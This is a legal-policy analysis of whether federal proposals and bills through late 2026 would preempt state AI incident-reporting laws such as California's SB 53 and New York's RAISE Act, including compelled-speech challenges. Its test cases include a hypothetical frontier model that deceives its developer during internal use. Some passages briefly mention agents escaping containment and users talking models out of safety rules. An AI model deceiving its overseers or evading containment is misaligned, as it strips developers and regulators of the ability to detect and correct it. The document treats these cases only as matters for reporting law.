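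The FCC has already tried to preempt state law from this position and lost. In 2018 it classified broadband as an information service, repealed its own net neutrality rules, and barred states from adopting similar ones. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit upheld the repeal but struck down the ban on state rules. The court wrote that where the FCC lacks authority to regulate, it "equally lacks the power to preempt state law". The Ninth Circuit followed that reasoning in *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022) and let California enforce its own net neutrality law. An AI developer challenging SB 53 in a California federal court would therefore face unfavorable binding precedent.

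*Mozilla* does give the FCC some support, because the court also upheld a rule that made broadband providers disclose how they manage their networks, even though broadband was then an information service. The FCC based that rule on a provision about identifying barriers that keep small businesses out of communications markets. It could try the same provision for AI, but a confidential report that a model helped to kill 60 people has no obvious connection to market entry. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so the FCC would have to persuade judges that its reading is the best one.

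The FCC has done little about the reporting standard in public. The day after Trump signed the order, Carr said that the agency would open the proceeding (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*). Five days later, he promised to keep an open mind (Bracken, 2025, *Brendan Carr says FCC will be 'open-minded' on Trump order*). But the FCC's 90-day period to act starts only when the Commerce Department publishes its list of onerous state laws. That list was due on March 11, 2026, and Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* (2026), written after that date, describes it as still pending. There has been no public sign since then of either the list or an FCC proceeding on AI reporting.

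### Compelled speech

The order's other concern, that states may force developers to disclose information unconstitutionally, does not depend on any agency's powers. The First Amendment restricts laws that compel speech as well as laws that forbid it, and it protects companies. Reporting duties are more exposed to a First Amendment challenge than conduct rules, because requiring a developer to tell the state about a theft of its model weights compels speech, whereas requiring it to secure the weights regulates conduct.

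Two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024 show how far that objection can go. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the owner of the social network X challenged a California law that required large platforms to report on their content policies to the attorney general, who would publish the reports. Platforms had to state whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and report figures on how they handled such posts. The court held that these provisions probably violated the First Amendment because they made a company express views on contested political subjects. California had called the law a transparency measure, but the court found no general exception for such measures.

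*NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided a few weeks earlier, is closer to the AI laws because it involved confidential reports. California had ordered online businesses to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content, plan how to reduce that risk, and give the assessments to the attorney general on request. The court held that this too was probably unconstitutional, and that the First Amendment applied even though the reports were confidential. The Supreme Court had taken a similar view in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), when it struck down California's demand that charities confidentially name their major donors.

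So a state cannot defend an incident-reporting requirement merely by pointing out that nobody outside government will read the reports, but confidentiality still helps. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. appeals court rejected an investment manager's objection to disclosing its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and stressed that the agency was the only audience. A company that has to publish a statement may seem to its customers to endorse it. A developer that files a form with Cal OES runs much less risk of that, and it can still publicly criticize the state's definition of an incident.

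The information a state requires probably matters more than who reads it. In *NetChoice*, the court suggested that a state might be allowed to make businesses measure and disclose certain other risks, but it objected to California making companies judge whether lawful speech was harmful to children. Reporting the date of an incident and plainly stating what happened requires no such judgment. Governments routinely collect facts like these, for example in tax returns and workplace injury reports, and a rule that made all such requirements suspect would be very impractical.

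A developer's strongest objection to the incident report would be to the requirement that it explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. In the hidden deception, the developer has to tell the state that its model's behavior demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". It could object that the state is making it express a disputed opinion in the state's words. In the weight theft, the explanation is almost purely factual, since it covers only whether someone took the weights and someone was hurt. The chemical attack falls in between. The developer has to acknowledge that its model contributed materially to the deaths, but a court would be unlikely to see that as a political opinion.

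Later Ninth Circuit rulings are somewhat encouraging for the states. Oregon requires drug makers to explain certain prices and price increases to a state agency. A trial judge held that this violated the First Amendment, but the Ninth Circuit reversed in *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), applying the lighter test that courts use for commercial speech. Oregon publishes much of what it receives, so California's confidential form should be easier to defend in that respect. But a developer could argue that the lighter test does not apply to incident reports, because they have less to do with selling a product than drug prices do, particularly if the model was never for sale.

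In November 2025, while an appeal was pending, the same court blocked a California law requiring companies to publish reports on their climate-related financial risks but declined to block another requiring them to report their greenhouse gas emissions. The court gave no reasons, so this is weak evidence, but the split matches the difference between assessing a risk and reporting a fact. On that basis, the internal-use summary is more vulnerable to legal challenge than the incident report, and the frameworks that large developers must publish are more vulnerable than either.

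A ruling against a state on this ground would hold that the Constitution forbids a government to demand the information in that way, whether or not Congress had passed an AI law. Because the ruling would not rest on preemption, a savings clause could not save the duty. The state could instead rewrite the form, for instance by dropping the request for reasons, though this would not help against a federal clause that bars state reporting altogether. The ruling would also limit the federal government, because if California may not require a developer to explain why a deception was dangerous, an FCC standard that required the same explanation would be open to the same challenge.

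### What federal officials have done

The order also directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. One ground it lists is preemption by "existing Federal regulations", which cannot support a challenge to a duty to report AI incidents when no federal regulation covers them. The Justice Department could raise the First Amendment instead, but it might first have to show that it can sue over speech rights that belong to developers.

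There is no public sign that the Justice Department or the Commerce Department has acted against the reporting duties in SB 53 or the RAISE Act. But the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which dealt mainly with discrimination by automated systems. Colorado replaced that law in May 2026 before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal law would impliedly preempt a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The order had called for that statement to cover state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs, which incident-reporting duties do not do.

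Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed a bill requiring AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. The White House called the bill unfixable. Fiefia withdrew it earlier this year and plans to reintroduce it next session, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The White House needs no legal authority to oppose a state bill in this way, and a legislator from the president's party has reason to take its opposition seriously.

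### The White House's recommendations to Congress

The order also called for a legislative proposal, which the White House published on March 20, 2026, as four pages of recommendations with no statutory text. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* quotes its main request, that Congress "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens". PBS's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* reports the proposal's three more specific limits on states. They should not "regulate AI development", penalize developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models, or unduly burden people's use of AI for things that would be lawful without it.

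The phrase "regulate AI development" differs from the wording of the 2025 moratorium, which protected AI models. Development is an activity, like running a railroad or a benefit plan, and courts held in the railyard and Vermont cases that requiring reports about an activity can count as regulating it, so this wording hurts the states. But SB 53 also covers storage, use and deployment, so California could argue that an incident involving a released model falls outside the ban.

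On that reading, the state could still require a report of the chemical attack. The developer might invoke the rule about third parties, since it was the killers who broke the law. But the state would be penalizing the developer for failing to report, and a developer that reported on time would owe nothing for the attack itself. The same answer works for the weight theft, where the model was finished and in storage. The hidden deception is harder because the answer depends on what the model was doing. If it was answering staff emails, the state can call that use, but if it was writing code for its successor, it was doing AI development by any ordinary definition. The leading companies increasingly use their models for such work.

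Just Security raised a version of this problem when it asked whether a law regulates development or deployment if it requires developers to report their safety tests but doesn't require any tests. The recommendations don't answer that question. The internal-use summary would be more exposed to preemption than the incident report, and the framework duty would be even more exposed.

An incident report should easily pass the "undue burden" test if a court considers only the work involved, because the form has four items. The phrase comes from cases about state interference with interstate commerce, in which courts weigh a law's burden against its local benefits. But as Just Security pointed out, the White House version leaves out the benefits. A state could not argue that learning about a loss of control justifies the work of reporting it. It would have to show that the work is trivial, which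 would get harder if New York added follow-up reports on causes and remedies.

A broader recommendation could make these distinctions irrelevant. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, the White House also wants Congress to keep states out of "areas better suited to the Federal Government". Catastrophic risk from frontier models is an obvious candidate, since it involves weapons, theft by foreign actors and national security. If Congress enacted that language as written, it would probably preempt the duty to report incidents in all three test cases. The recommendations would preserve generally applicable laws, such as those against fraud, but neither state's reporting duty is generally applicable. Just Security counted laws that impose reporting requirements on frontier developers among the proposal's chief targets.

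The recommendations also do not offer a federal reporting requirement in exchange. They advise Congress against "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", according to R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*. They suggest that national security agencies learn about frontier models in consultation with developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026). Such consultation is much weaker than a duty to report within 72 hours.

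### Senator Blackburn's bill

Senator Marsha Blackburn, who helped defeat the moratorium, wrote her own national framework, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. A change between the bill's first outline and its first full draft determines what would happen to incident reports.

The *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, an outline from Senator Blackburn's office, resembles SB 53. Large frontier developers would have to adopt protocols for catastrophic risk, publish transparency reports and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. The department would also set up a way for developers and their employees to report critical safety incidents anonymously. In return, the same section would preempt state laws "related to the regulation of frontier AI developers" regarding how they manage catastrophic risk.

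That wording would almost certainly cover the incident report. It refers to developers, so the state could not argue that its law regulates only companies and not models. "Related to" is close to the phrase that the Supreme Court read broadly for benefit plans in *Gobeille*, and reporting would be a large part of the federal scheme, as it was in that case. The wording also nearly matches SB 53's clause displacing local rules. If California would use that clause to block a city's reporting duty, it could hardly argue in federal court that the same words do not cover reporting.

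The emergency notice would probably be preempted too, since the outline has no exception for imminent danger and its savings provision covers only generally applicable law. The government might also learn less under the federal replacement, a channel for anonymous reports with no deadline and no clear duty on developers to use it. If the developer in the hidden deception example did not report the incident, Homeland Security might learn of it only from an employee.

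Blackburn released the full draft on March 18, 2026, two days before the White House published its recommendations. She had worked on it with the White House, according to Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026). The 291-page draft contains catastrophic-risk duties and a clause preempting state laws on that subject, but the summary in her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions neither.

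The remaining clauses are narrower. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes preemption that varies by title. Some titles displace conflicting state laws, and the two on protecting minors let states adopt stronger protections. A general savings clause preserves generally applicable laws, such as the common law and sector-specific regulation. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not fit that description comfortably, but falling outside a savings clause does not by itself preempt a law. Another provision has to displace it, and none that the law firm describes is aimed at incident reports.

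A developer would have to rely on implied preemption. Under the draft, the Department of Energy would test advanced AI systems and gather data on how likely they are to cause incidents such as loss of control. Developers that refused to take part could face fines of at least $1 million a day. A developer could easily take part in the federal program and also file state reports, since the program would test for possible incidents and the reports cover incidents that have already happened. It might still argue that a state report would expose what it had told the department in confidence. Unless the department's rules made incident details secret, however, the state would probably win in all three test cases.

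## The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as an alternative to the full draft Senator Blackburn had released eleven weeks earlier. For three years, the act would bar states from regulating the development of AI models and would require developers to report critical safety incidents to a federal office.

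Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined in releasing the 269-page text, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted the next day that the sponsors had not yet introduced it as a bill and wanted comments first.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would forbid a state to "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". This clause is much narrower in subject than the 2025 moratorium, which covered AI models and systems in general. But the moratorium barred only enforcement, while this clause would also stop states from passing new laws of the forbidden kind. If California tried to expand incident reporting during the three years, the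 expansion would face the same test as the existing duty.

The section then lists what it would not preempt:

- Laws of general applicability, and remedies under a state's common law.
- Laws applicable to "activities occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model, including laws on the use of products built from it.
- Powers that the draft itself gives to states, and state laws that support the exercise of those powers.

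The first item does not protect the state reporting duties, because those duties bind only frontier developers. The second might protect them, depending on when a model counts as deployed.

### Where development ends

The draft defines development as "acts performed or directed by a developer" with respect to a model before its deployment. Its examples are choosing training objectives, training or substantially modifying the model's weights, and evaluating whether the model is safe or capable enough to deploy. The definition can therefore cover anything a developer does with respect to a model before deployment, but nothing afterward.

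Obernolte and Trahan defined "deploy" twice. For the draft as a whole, it means making a frontier model available to a third party, except to help develop or assess the model. The preemption section defines it as making a model "available for use, copying, or combination with other software" and does not mention a third party. Courts normally apply a section's own definition to that section, so the second definition should determine what states may regulate.

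Under that definition, a company that gives a finished model to its own engineers has arguably deployed it. A state could point out that one definition requires a third party and the other does not, a difference that courts often treat as deliberate. It could also cite the phrase "internally deployed models" in the draft's reporting section.

A developer has a good reply, which is that running a model can't always count as deployment, because the draft treats evaluation before deployment as part of development and nobody can evaluate a model properly without running it. A court could reconcile the two by treating tests as development and ordinary work as deployment, even when the only users are staff. That is probably the best reading of the text, though the drafters may have overlooked the mismatch. Adding "to a third party" to the second definition would defeat the state's argument.

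### Is filing a report an act of development?

Even if the model has not been deployed under either definition, a state could still argue that a duty to report an incident does not regulate development. Critical safety incidents, such as the theft of weights or a model deceiving its developer, are not actions the developer directed. The developer reports them afterwards and can do so without changing how it trains or evaluates models. The word "specifically" also supports this argument, because the reporting duty applies to incidents at every stage of a model's life. California's legislature gave monitoring "post-deployment impacts" as one of its reasons for the duty.

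A developer would say that the state is looking at the wrong act, because the law regulates the filing of the report. Filing a report about an unreleased model is literally an act with respect to that model before its deployment. But on that literal reading, the definition would also cover a company's press release about the model. The draft's examples all concern making a model or deciding whether it is ready, and a court could use them to limit the definition's general words, as the Supreme Court did in *Fischer*, the January 6 case.

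The developer's broader argument is that a state supervises AI development when it requires reports about what goes wrong in development. The reporting duty in California and New York applies to a company because it has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. The duty covers even models that nobody outside the company has used, and the statutes that impose it also require developers to manage catastrophic risk before release.

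Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a leading opponent of the draft, has made a version of this argument. Its paper *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) calls SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 "development-level laws by necessity" because only developers have the relevant information. ARI was trying to show how much damage the draft would do, but if Congress enacted it, developers could quote the paper against the states.

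The argument is weak, however. A tax return does not become a rule about how to run a business just because only the employer knows what it pays its staff. The developer is also not always the only one who knows about an AI incident. After the chemical attack, the police might know more than the developer about how the killers used the model.

The state has the stronger argument about the incident report, but only slightly. In the railyard case, Judge Graber treated a duty to report emissions like a duty to cut them. A judge taking that approach here would ask only whether the incident happened during development.

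### How the line splits the reporting duty

The *chemical attack* is the easiest of the three test incidents. The developer had released the model, so the attack came after deployment under both definitions, and the state could require the incident report. It could also require an emergency notice if more deaths were imminent. Neither state's four-item report has to discuss how the developer trained the model, though the developer might object that any serious account of the attack would lead back to its training.

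Read literally, the exception for post-deployment activities might save even more. It protects any law "applicable to" those activities, and SB 53 as a whole applies to released models, among others. A court would probably not read the exception as protecting all of SB 53, since a state could then regulate training freely by adding a sentence about deployment to its law. More likely, the state could enforce SB 53 for events after deployment but not for events before it.

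In the *hidden deception* example, only the company's staff used the model, but they used it for ordinary work, so the state could argue that it was already deployed under the preemption section's own definition. The same argument should apply if the model was writing code for its successor, because the report would be about the model that wrote the code, not the one still in development. If a court held that deployment requires release to outsiders, the state would have to win the harder argument that reporting does not regulate development at all.

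In the *weight theft*, the thieves copied the weights before release, but the duty to report arises only when someone is hurt and the developer learns why. If the developer had released the model by then, the state could call the report a post-deployment activity. The developer would answer that the theft is the event that matters. A state might also argue that the thieves deployed the model themselves by posting the weights online, because the definition does not specify who must make the model available. That reading seems wrong, because it would let thieves decide when a federal law stops applying to the company they stole from.

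The *internal-use summary* is more likely to be preempted than the incident report. If a model is deployed only when outsiders can use it, every assessment of an unreleased model's internal use comes before deployment. If staff use counts as deployment, the state can ask about risks that the company assesses while its staff are using the model. But many companies would assess those risks before letting staff use the model, and the draft lists evaluating whether a model is safe enough to deploy as an example of development. A state could reply that summarizing an assessment is different from making one, but those two activities are much more closely related than reporting a theft and training a model.

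| | If deployment requires release to outsiders | If ordinary use by staff is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report, chemical attack | Survives | Survives |
| Incident report, hidden deception | Could go either way | Probably survives |
| Incident report, weight theft | Probably survives if release came before the injury, otherwise could go either way | Same, but use by staff before the injury would also be enough |
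| Internal-use summary | Probably blocked | Partly blocked |
| Framework duty | Blocked for work before release | Blocked for work before staff use |

These results cover only the preemption clause. The draft is also awkward because, before the state's deadline passed, a company would have to decide whether the clause preempted its duty to report an incident. A cautious company would file anyway because the report is so short, but one with something to hide would have a defensible legal reason to wait.

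### What a law does and what it is called

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), an article for the Institute for Law & AI, gives the most detailed account of how courts might read "specifically regulating". Bullock notes that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase, so no precedent settles its meaning. He considers it clearly narrower than "relating to", which would displace any state law that refers to AI or has a connection with it. But he considers it broader than "expressly regulates", the wording of the federal law on spam email, under which a court looks only at whether the state law names the forbidden subject on its face.

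Bullock expected courts to take a position between the two, applying a functional test based on what a state law does. Even if a state labeled its law a regulation of deployment, the law would be preempted if it worked mainly to regulate development, or if companies could realistically comply only by changing how they develop models.

His main example was a case about pigs. In 2008 the Humane Society released an undercover video of workers at a California slaughterhouse dragging, kicking and shocking cows too sick to walk. California then barred slaughterhouses from buying or butchering animals that could not walk, or selling their meat, and required them to kill such animals humanely at once. Federal law let slaughterhouses keep pigs that could not walk and, if an inspector approved, process them for food. It also barred states from imposing requirements on a slaughterhouse's "premises,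 facilities and operations" that added to or differed from the federal ones.

The Humane Society argued that the ban on selling the meat was different from the other rules because it applied only after a slaughterhouse's operations had ended. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, Kagan (2012) wrote that the sales ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses to structure their operations" as the rest of the California law required. If the ban survived, a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced in some other way.

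The same reasoning applies easily to a conduct rule. Suppose New York banned companies from offering any model trained without a certain safeguard. The ban would apply at deployment, but a company could obey it only by training its models differently. A court that followed *National Meat* would probably treat the ban as a rule about development.

The incident report is much harder to describe as a command of this kind. A developer whose weights have been stolen can comply by sending the state four short items, then train its next model the same way. The prospect of reporting an embarrassing deception might encourage it to train more carefully, but that is an incentive, and Kagan described the sales ban as "something more than" an incentive. This distinction helps the states but does not settle the matter, because she did not hold that a state may always use incentives.

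A developer could use another part of her reasoning. The Court struck down the sales ban partly because California had designed it to help enforce the other rules. The attorney general can likewise learn from an incident report that a developer may have broken its own safety framework, which makes the report look like a tool for enforcing a conduct rule. But selling the forbidden meat was itself the offense, while having an incident is not, and a developer must report an incident even if it has broken no promise.

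The functional test that Bullock presented as a danger to state laws does endanger most of them, but it may help incident-reporting duties. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are labeled as laws about frontier developers, so a test based on labels would count against the reporting duty. Under a functional test, the judge looks at what the company has to do, which is very little. This advantage would shrink if New York added follow-up reports on causes and remedies, since a developer might have to investigate its own training to complete them. The advantage is also smaller for the internal-use summary.

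The precedent has other limits. The meat clause covered any additional or different requirement, while the draft covers only laws "specifically" regulating development, and Bullock acknowledged that his comparisons involved broader wording. Kagan also accepted that the meat clause distinguished what happens at a slaughterhouse from its other commercial dealings, and called the distinction a "fundamental feature" of the clause. The line between development and deployment is just as basic to the draft, so a state that writes its law to stay on the permitted side is not necessarily evading preemption.

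*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, an essay replying to Bullock, made the same point about evasion. It mainly objected that Bullock repeatedly wrote "AI development" where the draft refers to developing an AI *model*, which the draft defines as a set of weights. A company that builds a chatbot around somebody else's model is therefore developing a product, and the essay concluded that states could still regulate such products. Bullock had listed laws in Texas and Colorado as almost certain to be preempted, and the essay makes a good case that he overstated this.

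The missing word matters less for incident reports, because frontier developers do train models in the narrow sense. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* accepted that a few state frontier safety laws probably regulate model development. The two sides therefore disagreed about chatbots and hiring software but largely agreed that the laws containing the reporting duties were at risk of preemption. Neither side considered whether those duties might survive if other parts of the laws were preempted.

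### What "federalized" means

The draft's sponsors also treated each law as a whole. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 in one answer as laws that the draft would "federalize". Another answer lists laws that it would "preempt", including a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to the document, state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce "these standards".

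Roll Call pointed out that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The preemption section has "Federalization" in its title, but its operative sentence only displaces state law. Trahan's office seems to have meant that Congress would adopt something like the states' rules as it displaced them. State attorneys general would then enforce the federal version.

The document is better evidence that the sponsors expected the bill to preempt state reporting duties than that they meant to spare frontier laws. A state might cite the two lists to argue the opposite, but leaving those laws in force beside a federal version of them would not produce the single standard the document describes. Judges would give the document little weight, because they interpret the words Congress enacts, and an answer sheet from one member's office cannot extend a clause about "development"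 to cover "reporting".

*Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, agreed that the clause would probably affect the three frontier laws most. It also warned that many state laws do not neatly separate development from deployment. Its examples were laws on chatbots and hiring, but the warning applies equally to incident reports.

### The federal report

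Under the draft, a frontier developer would have to report a critical safety incident to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, within 15 days of discovering it. The report would give the date, the reason the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and other details. CAISI would keep the reports confidential and send Congress and the president anonymized totals each year. Much of this comes from SB 53.

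The definition of an incident does not. The draft lists three kinds:

- Someone gets into a frontier model's weights without authorization, alters them or copies them out.
- A model's "risk-mitigation measures" fail.
- The developer loses control of the model.

The Future of Privacy Forum noted that none of these requires anyone to be hurt. The developer in the weight theft would have to report within 15 days of discovering the theft. The Hugging Face hack, which California's officials considered below their threshold, would probably qualify too, since the agents escaped the environment that was supposed to contain them. Read literally, the second item might also require a report every time a user talked a model out of a safety rule, which could flood CAISI with trivial reports.

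In other ways the draft is narrower than the state laws. It has no separate item for a model that deceives its developer, although the hidden deception would probably count as a failure of the company's monitoring. It also has no item for an actual catastrophe. The chemical attack would be reportable if the killers had got around the model's safeguards, but if the developer had never built any safeguards against helping with nerve agents, it could argue that none had failed. Commerce could issue rules to carry out the section, but it would be better for Congress to fix the definition.

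The draft also changes who must report. Its definition of a frontier developer requires more than $50 million in annual revenue, which the state laws do not. A startup below that threshold would owe no federal report, yet the ban on state laws would still protect it. The draft is tougher than the state laws on developers with revenue between $50 million and $500 million, because it would let the government seek penalties of up to $1 million a day from any frontier developer, while the state penalties apply only to large ones.

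A developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office and the Future of Privacy Forum both describe this as a report to CAISI, but the draft's text does not require developers to send it there. Because the 15-day rule applies "except as provided" in the 24-hour rule, a developer could argue that it never has to tell CAISI about these incidents.

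California and New York require large developers to submit summaries of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, by default every three months. The draft would keep little of this requirement. CAISI would have to set up a way for large developers to submit such reports, but nothing in the reporting section requires developers to submit them.

Under the draft, a state attorney general could opt in to receive the reports that developers send to CAISI, and could then sue developers for violating the federal duty. This would help in the weight theft, where the attorney general might learn of the theft months earlier than under state law. But the option depends on Commerce Department regulations, and the draft sets no deadline for writing them. The reports would also go to the attorney general, so California's emergency services office and New York's AI office would have to get them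 secondhand.

The preemption section sets no later start date, so the ban would begin on enactment, while CAISI would have 180 days to create its reporting channel. For up to six months, a company might have no enforceable duty to report an internal deception to anyone. The ban and the federal duty would later expire together. California's duty would then probably become enforceable again, since federal preemption suspends a state law without repealing it.

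### Could the federal report displace the state one by itself?

If a court decided that the ban on regulating development did not cover state incident reports, a developer could still argue that the federal reporting system displaced them. The draft's savings provisions would not prevent this argument, because each begins "Nothing in this section" and so limits only the preemption section. The reporting duty is in a different section, which does not protect state reports. The state in *Locke* lost a similar argument about where Congress had put a savings clause.

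The developer's case would resemble the one against Washington's reporting requirement for tankers, which was struck down because the Coast Guard already collected its own reports. The draft would let the Commerce Department prescribe the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of reports. A company could argue that Congress had again put one federal agency in charge, and that New York's 72-hour deadline interfered with the 15-day deadline Congress chose.

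The developer could also argue that a state reporting duty could undermine the draft's confidentiality protections. CAISI would have to restrict access to staff with "a specific need to know". A separate provision says that governments may not use certain information given to CAISI to regulate the company that supplied it. This provision covers information supplied for CAISI's general duties, and it is not clear whether that includes incident reports. If it does, a state could undo the protection by requiring the company to give the same facts to state regulators.

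The state could answer that the draft lets attorneys general receive the reports and sue over them, so Congress can hardly have thought that state knowledge of an incident would undermine the federal system. The developer would reply that a state with its own copy of the federal report has less need for another. Both points are fair, but a company can easily meet both deadlines by filing within 72 hours, and *Locke* relied on two centuries of federal control over shipping, a history that AI does not have.

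The state can also argue from the preemption section itself, which would displace state laws on development for three years and leave laws on later activities alone. That limit would mean much less if the reporting section implicitly displaced state reporting requirements for released models. A similar argument failed in *Geier*, but the carmaker there could point to a deliberate federal decision to give companies a choice. Nothing in the draft suggests that Congress wanted developers to be free not to tell a state about an incident.

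On balance, the state should win on the chemical attack, where the exception for post-deployment activities supports it. The implied preemption argument is stronger in the cases of weight theft and hidden deception, because the federal and state reports would cover much the same facts and the exception may not apply. The argument is weakest for a small developer that owes no federal report, because the state report would not duplicate anything.

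### Objections from both sides

Opponents of preemption attacked the draft at once. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that it would turn what is now a minimum for state AI laws into "a federal ceiling", Roll Call reported. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". On incident reporting alone, the draft comes closer to that goal than the White House's recommendations did. It would require reports of some incidents that state laws don't cover, but it would drop the internal-use summary and New York's faster deadline.

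Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a tech trade group that generally supported the effort, told Roll Call that the draft's auditing and data-sharing requirements could put trade secrets at risk. House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, partly because the Commerce Department has far more capacity to write and enforce detailed rules than any state agency. But he thought its preemption made it harmful overall, chiefly because it would block stronger state laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029. He wanted Congress to preempt only the kinds of state law that it replaced with federal rules. That would save many state laws, but not those on incident reporting, because he listed "incident reporting bills" among the things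 states could reasonably give up in exchange for a strong federal duty.

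## The FRONTIER Act and its rivals, July to December 2026

Seven weeks after releasing the June draft, Obernolte and Trahan turned its frontier-model provisions into a separate bill. They introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act, as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists two more Republicans and two more Democrats as sponsors. The June draft barred states from regulating the development of AI models, and courts would have had to decide whether a duty to report incidents counted as regulating development. The new bill explicitly includes incident reporting among the subjects on which it restricts states.

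Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would forbid states to "adopt or enforce" any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in these areas:

- Transparency about catastrophic risk, including what a developer tells a state about its policies, test results and models.
- Audits and verification of a developer's risk management by outsiders.
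- Incident reporting, meaning a developer's reports to "any State, agency, regulator, or other governmental entity" about safety or security incidents involving an AI model. The examples include stolen weights, loss of control over a deployed model, a model's use in causing catastrophic harm, and the failure of a safeguard.

Under this wording, a state gains nothing by arguing that a report does not regulate a model or its development. The incident report and the emergency notice both fall within the third area, because the police are also a governmental entity. The internal-use summary falls within the first area.

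The list covers disclosure, audits and incident reports, but not conduct rules such as a requirement to protect model weights or to keep a dangerous model off the market. Section 9 would therefore not stop New York from ordering a developer to guard its weights against theft, but it might stop the state from requiring the developer to report a theft. Reporting duties fare worse than conduct rules under this section, whereas in every earlier federal text they fared at least as well.

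Section 9 covers the duty to publish a safety framework, which is disclosure, but not the duty to comply with it, which is conduct. It would also only partly block the recommendations that Governor Newsom announced in November. It would stop California from expanding incident reports or requiring independent tests during training, but it doesn't address emergency shutdowns or limits on using AI to design its successors.

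A developer could still challenge such conduct rules as impliedly preempted. The bill would require large developers to follow their own frameworks, and it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would make that power the exclusive means for federal officials to act on such a risk, but it does not mention state officials. A company could argue that a state shutdown order obstructs a federal decision to leave the model running, much as Honda argued in *Geier*. That argument would be stronger if the Secretary had considered suspending the model and decided not to.

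### Which obligations are "new"?

The bill defines neither "new" nor "substantive", but "substantive" is easier to interpret. It must cover at least some duties to report, because the bill applies the phrase "substantive obligations" to incident reporting, and that entry would otherwise have no effect. A state could argue under the 2025 moratorium that filing a form is merely procedural, but that argument fails here. The word "substantive" probably exempts only details such as which online portal a developer must use.

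"New" is much harder to interpret, and whether SB 53 and the RAISE Act survive depends on it. On the ordinary reading, an obligation is new if a state creates it after the bill becomes law. If the president signed the bill in March 2027, California's reporting duty would already be more than a year old and New York's would have been in force since January, so both would survive. A rule that New York's AI office adopted that May, requiring follow-up reports on causes and remedies, would be preempted.

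The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, described the bill in much the same way, writing that the federal framework would take precedence over "new state laws" on incident reporting and the other subjects. The drafting history also gives this reading some support. The June draft would have forbidden states to "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" the laws it covered. The July bill uses only "adopt or enforce", dropping "continue in effect", the phrase that most clearly covered existing laws.

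The sponsors' own summary suggests instead that the clause would displace existing state reporting duties. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan wrote that the clause "is aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and gave SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples, though this could mean that the clause is aimed only at their expansion. In the sponsors' announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte promised "a uniform national standard" for reporting catastrophic risk. Reporting would not be uniform if the three state duties remained in force alongside a federal one.

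A developer could reconcile the summary with the text by reading "new" to mean "additional to what this Act requires". A state duty would then be new if federal law did not already impose it, however old the state law was. This reading resembles the "in addition to" wording of the medical device clause in *Stengel*. Even New York's 72-hour report would probably count as new, because it sends information to a second government. The weakness of this reading is that Congress has for decades used "in addition to" to express that meaning, and the drafters chose a different word.

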